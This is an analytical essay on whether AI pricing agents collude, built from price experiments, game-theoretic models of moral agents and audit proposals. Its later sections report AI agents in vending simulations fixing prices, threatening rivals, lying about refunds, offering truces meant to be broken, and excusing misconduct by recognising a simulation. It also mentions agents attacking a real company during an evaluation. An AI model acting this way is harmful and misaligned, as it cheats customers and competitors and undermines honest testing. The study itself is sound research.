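Real competitors often buy their pricing software from different suppliers. Lee therefore put four sellers in one market and varied which models ran them, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, all with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each, and prompted the models only to seek long-run profit. Lee measured how well buyers did with an index that is 1 at the competitive price and 0 at the monopoly price.

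| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

In the GPT market, prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left. The sellers' profits were slightly below the competitive level, so the profit index alone would misclassify them as competitive. In four of the twenty all-Gemini runs, every seller opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

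Mixing models doesn't reliably restore competition. Across all combinations, the profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini seems to raise prices in most markets it joins because it starts with higher prices than the other models and is still charging more when its early price cuts end. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the single-model average. None of the other effects of mixing remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

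The sellers that pushed prices up didn't profit most. When two Gemini agents shared a market with two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Despite the small difference in price, DeepSeek's agents had a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini's 0.59. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. A court that blamed the seller that profited most would therefore miss the one that raised the price.

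After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a rival's new undercutting by cutting its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and Claude did so 18 percent of the time. Prices in these markets therefore stayed high even though sellers seldom punished undercutting. This harms buyers much as a cartel does, but it doesn't clearly meet Harrington's definition of collusion.

Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek agents wrote "collude" or "collusion" in their notes in 21 to 34 percent of periods, and GPT agents almost never did. So three of the models could apply the concept to their situation even though the prompt didn't mention it. This is closer to evidence about responsibility than the prices are, but it is still weak, because a word count doesn't distinguish a plan to collude from a warning against it.

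### How a model receives and uses information

The same model can compete or charge high prices depending on how its owner sets it up. Bichler and colleagues compared two main designs. In one, much like Fish and colleagues' design, the model receives the full price history and sets a new price every period. In the other, it receives only a summary of past results, and every 25 periods it assigns probabilities to a range of prices. A program then uses those probabilities to draw the actual prices. The second design is much cheaper to run.

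Pairs of agents with the first design kept prices high even when the cheapest seller got every buyer, while pairs with the second design moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues explain that an agent with a full history can recognise and maintain a shared high price, whereas an agent working from summaries tends to give up on high prices that haven't been profitable. But the two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the result.

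Agents with different designs sometimes settled into a price cycle instead of a stable price. One kept its price high, and the other charged just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win back some sales and then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost throughout.

The cheaper design also made money against simpler competitors. Standard bandit learners need between 100,000 and 10 million periods to reach competitive prices, and a language model can undercut them while they learn. An owner might therefore choose a language model because it competes well against older software, then end up charging high prices once rivals buy one too.

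### Instructions not to collude

The simplest remedy would be to tell the agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues added this instruction to GPT-5 Mini's prompt, without explaining how to follow it. For two patient sellers, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above the cost of production.

This is a large effect, but it pushes prices below the normal competitive level. If both sellers charge 1.04, either could more than triple its profit by raising its own price to about 1.33, which no law on collusion forbids. GPT-5 Mini also charged about 1.05 when Keppo and colleagues simply told it to care only about immediate profit, so its low prices may reflect poor pricing as much as obedience. Such prices bring the combined gains of buyers and sellers close to the maximum, but the Nash product is far lower than under ordinary competition because the sellers earn almost nothing.

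Other experiments found smaller effects. When Garra added a warning to the profitability prompt that someone was monitoring the market, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, still above the competitive price. Lee reports that *Institutional AI* found that a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion between language models choosing quantities, while external enforcement did. One of its three models was GPT-5 Mini, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain why its result differs from Keppo and colleagues'. The kind of market and the wording of the instruction also differed.

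An agent that obeys an instruction not to collude gives up profit for the sake of buyers, which comes closer to responsible behaviour than anything else in these experiments. But it was the experimenter who decided to protect the buyers. A seller who benefits from high prices has little reason to include the instruction, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether the seller had done so.

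### Damages and additional sellers

Garra also tested two remedies that don't rely on the seller's goodwill, with seven runs for each combination of remedy and prompt. The first, expected damages, keeps a running total of how much each seller has overcharged, multiplies it by the estimated chance that an authority would notice, and subtracts the result from the seller's profit. The agents see only the reduced profit, not the formula.

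The design follows Harrington's earlier model of cartels. In that model, a fixed fine does not affect the price a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same regardless of the overcharge, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price.

The second remedy was to add a third seller that chose prices at random around the two-seller competitive level. This seller wasn't a language model and didn't try to undercut anyone. The table gives the average price the two language models charged under each remedy.

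| Remedy | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 |

With the profitability prompt, damages brought the price close to the competitive level of 1.47. The deduction for damages averaged less than 5 percent of gross profit, and Garra found no clear sign in the agents' plans that they knew about it. They charged less because high prices had become less profitable, as the view that responsibility comes from incentives would predict, and not because they had become more concerned about buyers.

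Adding the random seller lowered prices further, to below about 1.38, which Garra gives as the competitive price for a market with such a seller. Part of the drop is the effect of having another competitor, and the rest may come from the difficulty of coordinating with a seller whose prices follow no pattern. The smallest change, replacing the profitability prompt with the undercutting prompt, lowered the price by 0.33, more than the damages did.

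Keppo and colleagues found that a single Q-learning rival stopped a patient language model from settling on a high price. After 1,000 periods, the lower of the two prices averaged 2 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning, and 8 percent when it was still learning. These figures understate the average price because they leave out the higher-priced seller.

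But simple rivals don't always keep prices down. Bichler and colleagues found that language models could keep prices high when competing with programs that follow a basic undercutting rule. The model sets a high price, the program charges slightly less, and both prices stay well above cost. A seller that sets prices at random can't be led in this way, but few firms would want to use one.

### Certifying pricing agents

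A regulator could also test pricing agents and certify those that compete. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing the data that a pricing program collects. The test uses a form of regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned if it had replaced one of its prices with another every time it charged that price, while other sellers' prices stayed the same.

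The two-seller example shows why regret can expose collusion. If both sellers bring 3 units every day, each earns 18 but could have earned 20 by bringing 4, so each has a regret of 2 a day. If both bring 4, neither could have done better, so their regret is zero. The test doesn't depend on motives or messages, so it would also detect collusion between two bandit learners that had started colluding without knowing about each other. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that when the cheapest seller gets every buyer, programs whose regret of this kind disappears over time end up with almost no profit.

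To calculate regret, an auditor must estimate what the seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. Certifying a language model is even harder, because the model alone doesn't determine the outcome. The same model may behave differently if it gets another prompt, or a summary instead of a full price history. Rivals matter too. Lee's DeepSeek agents competed fairly well among themselves but joined Gemini agents in charging high prices. A certificate would have to cover the whole system as installed, and the auditor would need to repeat the test when rivals changed their software.

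Passing the audit would show that an agent takes every opportunity to gain at its rivals' expense, which protects buyers as long as the sellers compete. It wouldn't make the agent responsible in Deshmukh and Srinivasa's sense. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator in the standard Prisoner's dilemma would fail the same audit, because its regret is 4 in every round.

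## Whether an agent that cooperates will also collude

In the two-seller example, a seller that brings 3 units cooperates with its rival and colludes against the buyers. Concern for its fellow player therefore gives an agent a reason to collude. Whether it does so depends on whose payoffs that concern covers, and a small change in how the concern is defined can reverse the result.

### Concern for the rival and concern for the buyers

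Suppose a transcended seller identifies with its rival at distance 1, so the rival's profit has weight γ. The table gives the weighted sum of the two profits for each outcome.

| Rival's profit counted | Rival brings 3 | Rival brings 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bring 3** | 18 + 18γ | 15 + 20γ |
| **Bring 4** | 20 + 15γ | 16 + 16γ |

If the rival brings 3, bringing 3 is better when 3γ > 2, or γ > 2/3. If the rival brings 4, bringing 3 is better when 4γ > 1, or γ > 1/4. Colluding is therefore dominant once γ exceeds 2/3, even in a single round with no threats. In the standard Prisoner's dilemma, an agent also needs γ above 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, so a designer who raises γ enough for an agent to pass that test also makes it collude as a seller.

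Now suppose the seller gives the buyers' surplus the same weight as the rival's profit.

| Buyers counted too | Rival brings 3 | Rival brings 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bring 3** | 18 + 36γ | 15 + 44.5γ |
| **Bring 4** | 20 + 39.5γ | 16 + 48γ |

Bringing 4 units is better by 2 + 3.5γ if the rival brings 3, and by 1 + 3.5γ if the rival brings 4. Competing is therefore dominant at every γ. The more the seller cares about others, the more strongly it prefers to compete, because the buyers lose more than the rival gains when the seller holds back a unit. Counting the buyers as ten people at the same distance makes no difference, because their weighted surpluses add up to the same total.

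The seller can regard buyers as much more remote than its rival and still compete, so leaving them out is a much more serious error than misjudging their distance. With γ at 0.8 and the rival at distance 1, matching a rival's 3 units is better only if the buyers' weight is below about 0.06, which puts them more than 12 away.

### Homo moralis

A different kind of concern comes from asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe an agent that gives some weight to this question and the rest to its own payoff. If π(x, y) is the agent's payoff from doing x while its partner does y, its utility is

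**u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)**

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish, which corresponds to Binmore's silent answer to his mother. An agent with κ = 1, which Alger and Weibull call *homo kantiensis* after Kant, does whatever would earn it the most if everyone else did the same.

*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives an equivalent description for larger groups. The agent calculates its expected payoff as if each other player would switch to the agent's own strategy with probability κ. It need not believe that anyone will switch, whereas Hofstadter's superrational player expects its partner to make the same choice.

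In the standard Prisoner's dilemma, the utilities are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6 | 6κ |
| **Defect** | 10 − 9κ | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator when κ > 4/9 and against a defector when κ > 1/6, so it is dominant when κ > 4/9. When κ is between 1/6 and 4/9, the agent prefers to do the opposite of what its partner does, as a transcended agent does over a wider range.

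*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) attributes to Alger and Weibull the claim that homo moralis plays the Prisoner's dilemma selfishly unless κ is exactly 1. The claim can't be right for these payoffs. At κ = 1/2, cooperating is worth more than defecting both when the other player cooperates (6 versus 5.5) and when the other player defects (3 versus 1).

Homo moralis needs to know only its own payoffs, so a partner can't get it to cooperate by exaggerating what the partner would gain. But a selfish partner can still exploit it, because once κ exceeds 1/6, it cooperates even with a partner it knows will defect, and receives nothing.

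For a seller that considers what would happen if both sellers did the same, the table becomes:

| | Rival brings 3 | Rival brings 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bring 3** | 18 | 15 + 3κ |
| **Bring 4** | 20 − 4κ | 16 |

If the rival brings 3, bringing 3 is better than bringing 4 when κ > 1/2. If the rival brings 4, the threshold is 1/3. Colluding by bringing 3 is therefore the dominant strategy when κ > 1/2.

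### Why the thresholds match those for grim trigger

The thresholds for κ, 4/9 and 1/2, are the same as those for δ under grim trigger. Defecting against grim trigger earns a discounted average of (1 − δ)T + δP per round. Homo moralis values defecting on a cooperator at (1 − κ)T + κP. Each agent compares its value with R, so both thresholds are (T − R)/(T − P).

The prospect of mutual defection deters both agents from defecting, but only the patient player, who uses a grim-trigger strategy, expects it to actually happen if they defect. The moral player, homo moralis, considers it as a hypothetical. The two behave alike only against a cooperator. If the other player defects, the grim-trigger player stops cooperating, while homo moralis may continue indefinitely.

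### Whom a seller can universalise over

An agent that universalises asks "what if everyone did this?", where "everyone" means the agents that face the same choice. In *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, consumers universalise over other consumers. Sellers can do the same with other sellers, but the question leaves out buyers, because they don't decide how much output to bring to market. If every seller restricted output, each would earn 18 instead of 16, so a seller that reasons this way can join a cartel without judging it wrong.

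Concern for the rival does not correct the error either. In a Berge equilibrium, the players' choices serve one another's payoffs. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) cites a proof that in symmetric games, where all players have the same choices and payoffs, efficient Berge equilibria are nearly always also Kantian equilibria, in which players choose by universalising. Both approaches can therefore lead two sellers to the same collusive outcome.

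A designer could make the agent take the buyers into account without changing the formula. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether it will be one of the two sellers or the buyers, treated as a single party, and considers each of the three roles equally likely. If everyone brings 3 units when selling, the agent's expected payoff is 54/3, or 18. If everyone brings 4, it is 64/3, or about 21.3. Bringing 4 also earns a selfish seller more in a single round, so competing is dominant at every κ.

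Alger and Weibull also ask which degree of morality, κ, would survive if agents with higher material payoffs became more common and nobody could observe another's preferences. It equals the assortativity of matching, which is roughly how much more often agents meet their own kind than they would by chance. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that κ is therefore 0 under random matching. If many sellers used software from the same supplier, they would often meet copies of it, which would raise assortativity. In the two-seller example, assortativity above 1/2 would favour sellers moral enough to collude.

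### Training one model to be selfish and another to be moral

Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained versions of GPT-4o to follow these utility functions and tested them in both kinds of game. Their Prisoner's dilemma is sequential, so the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. If the first player has cooperated, a second player that also cooperates gives up T − R and gains nothing in return. The second player's choice is therefore a better test of sacrifice than a choice in simultaneous play. A first player may cooperate out of self-interest, hoping the second will cooperate too.

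They first tested the original GPT-4o in 50 sessions, with six sets of payoffs and no memory between games. The table compares the model with 112 people from an earlier experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger.

| Rate of cooperation | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 30% | 97% |
| After the partner cooperated | 31% | 98% |
| After the partner defected | 6% | 2% |

GPT-4o cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs, although the prompt told it to maximise its points. People cooperated more when the payoff for cooperating was higher. The wording of the prompt also affected how often GPT-4o cooperated. With the instructions given to the human subjects, it cooperated 95 percent of the time even after a defection. Lu and colleagues suspect that it follows a fixed rule of cooperating where possible. Even when told to be purely self-interested, it always cooperated after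 its partner had. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated.

Lu and colleagues then trained one agent to be self-interested and another to be homo moralis with κ set to 1/2. Each learned from 400 worked examples of sequential Prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example gave the payoffs, step-by-step reasoning, and the best answer under the agent's utility function. In 320 examples, that answer differed from what other types, such as an altruist or someone averse to inequality, would have chosen. The researchers assumed in the examples that partners cooperate about as often as people do.

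The moral agent's instructions defined the moral payoff as what results "when both players adopt your own strategy" and did not mention anyone outside the game.

| Rate of cooperation after training | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 100% | 98% |
| After the partner cooperated | 0% | 89% |
| After the partner defected | 0% | 6% |

The first moves are almost useless for telling the two agents apart. The self-interested agent always cooperated when moving first, even though its stated beliefs implied that it would earn more by defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that it saw too many training examples in which cooperating first was the best choice. The agents' second moves differ clearly.

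The moral agent was least likely to return a partner's cooperation when the payoffs were T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, doing so only 32 percent of the time. This fits the theory, because T and S add up to 100 and two Rs to only 90, so an agent equally likely to move first or second does better on average if everyone follows a rule of exploiting cooperators. With R at 55 and P at 20, the training formula still favours defecting on a cooperator, but the moral agent cooperated every time.

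Both agents also departed from their utility functions in a game they hadn't trained on. In the most unequal version of the ultimatum game, a player could accept 15 points or refuse and get 10. The self-interested agent always refused and the moral agent accepted only 2 percent of the time, although both utility functions favour accepting. It is therefore risky to assume that an agent's behaviour in a new setting comes from the utility function used in training.

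### Prices set by the two agents

Lu and colleagues next had pairs of agents set prices in the market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. They used the two prompts from Fish and colleagues and called the profitability prompt "collusive" and the undercutting prompt "competitive". Each pair played three runs of 300 rounds with each prompt. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

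| Sellers | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two original GPT-4o agents | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Two moral agents | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Self-interested agent facing a moral one | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Moral agent facing a self-interested one | 1.683 | 1.490 |

The pairs of moral agents charged the lowest prices with both prompts, which benefits buyers whatever the reason. With the collusive prompt, buyers' surplus, calculated from the demand formula, is about 43 percent higher at the moral agents' average price than at GPT-4o's.

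With both prompts, the moral agents charged less than the theory predicts, and with the second they charged even less than the competitive price. The predicted one-period equilibrium price, calculated from the demand formula, is about 1.71 if both sellers have κ at 1/2 and universalise over each other.

Lu and colleagues say that prices below the competitive level are consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that could be universalised. But sellers would want every seller to charge the monopoly price. Concern for buyers would lower prices, since an agent that valued buyers' surplus as much as profit would want prices close to the cost of 1.

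There is no direct evidence that the moral agent was concerned about the buyers' interests. The agents wrote an explanation with every price, but Lu and colleagues quote none in which the moral agent considers the buyers. They report that it responded quickly to the competitive prompt, tried riskier prices, and seldom changed its price once it had settled on one. The prompt mentioned customers only to say that none would pay more than $4.51.

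A side effect of training seems at least as likely an explanation. With each prompt, the self-interested agents also charged less than the original GPT-4o, and their drop in price was more than half as large as the moral agents' drop. The moral part of the training can't explain that share of the moral agents' drop. Training on these games also changed behaviour that has little to do with them. For example, the model's resistance to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards rose from 0.22 to 0.84 on a standard benchmark.

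The low prices also depended on the rival. When a moral agent faced a self-interested one, it charged slightly more than its rival under both prompts and stayed above the competitive price. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the moral agent's reluctance to change its price, which let the self-interested agent earn more.

Another of their tests does involve outsiders. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, the agents rated how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more pedestrians. The self-interested agent's rating was 87.5 percent when a coworker would be riding along but 20 percent for a family member. The moral agent was more consistent, at about 65 percent in both cases. But this prompt mentioned the pedestrians and described what would happen to them, while the pricing prompt gave no such information about buyers.

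### Where the summaries and the results differ

Lu and colleagues write in their introduction that, with the competitive prompt, the self-interested agent prices at the competitive level and the moral agent significantly below it. The self-interested agents' average price, 1.475, does match the competitive level. But the results section describes their prices as "highly-dispersed" around that level and sometimes staying above it, so the average does not show that the agents settled on the competitive price. It also describes the moral agents' prices as only slightly below the competitive level in many rounds. Their average is 2.5 percent below it, which is a small difference to infer from three runs.

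In a later policy paper, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu overstate the contrast further. They write that the self-interested agent "settles at monopoly pricing" when told not to undermine profits. In the original study, its average price was 1.726, a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also write that GPT-4o's prices at times exceeded the monopoly level, which contradicts the original study. They may be using newer runs, since some of their estimates of GPT-4o's preferences also differ.

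### What a joint test can establish

Neither game alone can show whether an agent cares about everyone its choice affects. An agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's dilemma may care only about its partner, and one that competes in a market may care only about itself.

Lu and colleagues' results illustrate the first problem. In the Prisoner's dilemma, after a partner had cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated 98 percent of the time and the moral agent 89 percent. Yet in the pricing game GPT-4o charged the highest prices and the moral agent the lowest. The self-interested agent, which never cooperated in that situation, charged prices in between. Cooperation in the Prisoner's dilemma therefore predicted prices poorly, at least for these three agents.

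But the two games differed in too many ways to show why. One lasted a single round with known payoffs, while the other lasted 300 rounds with a demand formula the agents had to discover. A better test would keep the payoffs the same and vary only who else is affected. An experimenter could use the two sellers' payoffs of 20, 18, 16 and 15, and tell the agent that its partner has already chosen 3. In one version nobody else is affected, and in the other the agent learns what its choice would cost the buyers.

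| Agent | Nobody else affected | Buyers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 4 |
| Identifies only with its partner, γ above 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Homo moralis among sellers, κ above 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Identifies equally with partner and buyers, γ above 2/3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last agent changes its choice. A selfish agent can't imitate this pattern without giving up 2 points in the first version.

Even so, the agent earns more by choosing 4 in the second version, so concern for buyers could be a convenient excuse. In a repeated market, competing would cost the agent money. Suppose the rival has announced that it will use grim trigger, and δ is 0.9. Colluding is then worth 180 and competing 164. An agent that understands this and still competes gives up 16 for the buyers' sake, provided that its prompt contained no instruction to avoid collusion.

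Chen and colleagues recommend testing agents in several games before release, with the Prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game to test cooperation and a repeated pricing game to test competition. They also recommend varying the payoffs, because an agent that has only learned to cooperate in familiar games will barely respond to the changes. GPT-4o would fail that check. But an evaluator who scored the two kinds of game separately could still pass an agent that cooperates out of concern for its partner and competes only because it hasn't found out how to collude. To detect such an agent, the evaluator would have to explain to it how collusion would raise its profits and see whether it still competes.

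## Whether behaviour in these games predicts behaviour in use

Testing an agent in several games before release is useful only if the results carry over to the agent's work. Some researchers who study cooperation between AI agents argue that another round of the Prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to help anyone predict what an agent will do once it has an email account and a budget.

### The sceptics' case

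The Prisoner's dilemma is common in the text that language models learn from, usually alongside the standard analysis, so a model may recognise the game and reproduce a familiar answer. Replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters helps only a little, because the order of the four payoffs is enough to identify the game. The model's answer may therefore not predict its behaviour in use, where it will face dilemmas that nobody has written about.

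The payoff table also lists the agent's two possible actions and their effects on the partner. Outside the laboratory, an agent has to notice for itself that its choice affects someone else, think of a cooperative option and estimate how much it would lose by choosing it. A model that always picks the cooperative action from a list might never think of such an action unprompted.

The stakes are also fictional, since a model that turns down 4 points loses nothing it could have used. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a payoff table is easy to recognise. Real agents can negotiate, lie, build a reputation and refuse to deal with partners they distrust, but an anonymous single round allows none of this.

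Sceptics also worry that a model may look cooperative only because it can't work out that defecting would give it a higher payoff, and that a later version may defect once it can. De Melo and colleagues found that older models often misjudged simple payoffs but newer ones didn't, which somewhat weakens this objection.

More realistic simulations would address several of these complaints, but their results are harder to interpret. If an agent ruins a negotiation, it may have been selfish, planned poorly or misread an email.

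### Measuring properties instead of outcomes

The sceptics would therefore break cooperation down into the properties that produce it and test each separately. Their list of these properties, from a 2025 workshop, has five groups.

| Group | Examples of what to measure |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Willingness to help others at a cost, spite, impartiality between partners, patience |
| Modelling itself and others | Predicting how others will react, judging whom to trust |
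| Communication and commitment | Keeping costly promises, making credible ones, deceiving, threatening |
| Norms | Recognising and following norms, helping to enforce them |
| Strategy | Finding equilibria, pursuing goals consistently, resisting exploitation |

This calls for two kinds of research. The first studies how a property of agents affects what happens when they interact. For example, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) found that language models sharing a resource used it more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The second measures how much of the property a given agent has, using many different tasks so that no single story or wording decides the result.

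The list doesn't classify the properties as good or bad. Keeping promises against one's own interest helps a cartel as well as two prisoners. The properties also overlap, and measuring them may predict little if the list omits or misdefines an important one. The sceptics therefore still want simulations, but as a check on predictions from the measured properties.

This makes the disagreement narrower than it first appears. To measure how willing an agent is to make sacrifices for others, a researcher has to offer it a choice between its own payoff and someone else's. Without the surrounding details, that choice looks much like one move in a Prisoner's dilemma.

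### What a small game can isolate

Defenders of the games value their simplicity. If a game lasts a single round and the agent knows that its partner has already cooperated, the experimenter can rule out strategic reciprocity and calculate how much weight the agent would have to put on its partner's payoff to explain its choice. The experimenter can also change one payoff and keep everything else the same, which gives a cleaner comparison than any simulated business allows.

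Small games also take little computation, so an experimenter can run one thousands of times with dozens of models and compare the results with those of human subjects. A single run of the simulated vending-machine business described below takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Published results from that simulation therefore often rest on five or six runs.

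Isolating a motive helps predict behaviour only if the motive is fairly stable. If an agent cares about its partner under one description of a game but not under another, even a perfect measurement of its motive under the first description is of little use for predicting its behaviour under the second.

### Personas and visible payoffs

Most of the evidence suggests that models behave differently when the same game is presented differently. Lorè and Heydari reported in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) that both the context around a game and its payoffs affected models' choices. Cobben and colleagues found that models cooperated much less when the story was removed, and Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o responded more to a game's wording than to its payoffs.

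In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) independently varied whether the prompt gave agents a persona and whether it showed them the payoffs. Groups of four agents played 53 scenarios about environmental policy under each of the four combinations. The agents ran on four small open models (two sizes of Qwen, one Llama and one Mistral).

In some scenarios the payoffs favoured a "tragedy", the equilibrium in which agents pursuing their own payoffs damage what they share. Groups with personas almost never reached it, even when they could see all the payoffs. Across all the scenarios, nearly all the equilibria these groups reached were "green transitions". Without personas and with the payoffs visible, the Qwen models reached the tragic equilibrium 65 to 90 percent of the time. Llama's behaviour barely changed between conditions, while Mistral's changed but did not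 reach the tragic equilibrium.

A persona can therefore make a model look much more responsible than it does when given only the payoffs. But a four-member group avoids the tragic equilibrium if even one member deviates, so the near-zero rates of that equilibrium don't mean that everyone cooperated. Larger models may also respond differently.

A deployed agent nearly always has a role written by its owner. If the role reliably produces good conduct, the people affected have little reason to complain that the conduct came from the prompt. But the next owner can write a different role, and a test of the model under the first role would no longer apply. Manoranjan and Gaikwad therefore regard such choices as governance decisions rather than technical details.

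### A simulated vending-machine market

Andon Labs built a test much closer to ordinary business. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. The prompt tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the score is an average over five runs.

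In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know their rivals are AI agents, but not which models they are, because the agents use human pseudonyms. An agent therefore can't use a rival model's known habits to decide when to defect.

Claude Opus 4.6 came up with the idea of colluding on its own, as nobody gives the seller agents a list of actions that includes it. According to Claude World, an unofficial site that summarises Andon Labs' report, the model recruited all three of its competitors (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) to an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

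Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and had stopped other misconduct, such as lying about refunds. In one run, the model wrote "is this 'collusion' something I'd get reported for?", concluded the rules allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they abandoned the agreed price.

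In most of the controlled pricing experiments, language models seldom punished a rival's price cut, or did so only weakly. If they can email each other, they can state the punishment in advance. A cartel with an agreed price and an explicit threat comes much closer to Harrington's definition of collusion than two programs that charge high prices without communicating. An experiment that doesn't let sellers talk may therefore underestimate how readily they would form a cartel.

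The next model, Claude Fable 5, colluded more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it started every cartel in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude and GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but after Andon Labs adjusted for this, its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double.

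In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered a price-fixing deal. Because it could label the conduct correctly, a questionnaire about business ethics would have given a misleading picture of how it would act. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that others could easily detect, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

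### Whether it matters that the market is simulated

Both models often wrote that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 once gave this as a reason to skip a payment to customers. Some observers think this excuses much of the models' behaviour, because an honest person can lie in the board game Diplomacy, and an agent told to do whatever it takes may reasonably infer that it is playing a similar game. Others reply that a model meant to have its own ethical standards should keep them even under such an instruction.

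Whether these games predict behaviour in use depends mainly on whether the model would behave differently if it thought the customers were real. Awareness of the simulation can make a model behave worse or better. Fable 5 used it as an excuse, but Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because of penalties the simulation might contain. The results therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how often these models would collude in a real market.

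For an agent's misbehaviour to stay within tests, the agent would have to recognise reliably where each test ends. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how agents from OpenAI attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Misbehaviour in a test is therefore still a concern if the agent can reach people outside it.

### Broken price agreements

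In July, Claude Opus 5 competed in the Arena with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), citing Andon Labs, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with 2 for Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. According to the news site Dagens, Opus 5's reasoning logs show that it offered truces intending to break them. The counts are hard to compare without knowing how many agreements each model entered. GPT-5.5, for example, had no price agreements to break because it never agreed to collude.

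Breaking a cartel agreement can help buyers, but a one-cent cut helps them very little. Suppose each of the three machines would have sold 100 bottles at $2.15, for a profit of $65. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so suppose that all 300 sales go to Sol at $2.14. Sol's profit is then $192. Its two rivals lose $130 in total, of which $127 goes to Sol and $3 to the buyers.

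Buyers gain more if breaking the agreement starts a price war. Dagens reports that Opus 5 at first cut its price to match. If competition had driven the price down to $1.50, the buyers of those 300 bottles would have saved $195.

The fairest comparison, though, is with what would have happened without an agreement. In the two-seller example, suppose a rival offers to hold output at 3 units. It does so if the agent accepts and brings 4 if the agent refuses.

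| Agent | Reply to the offer | Units brought | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal cartel member | Accepts | 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Deceiver | Accepts | 4 | 20 | 15 | 24.5 |
| Honest competitor | Refuses | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

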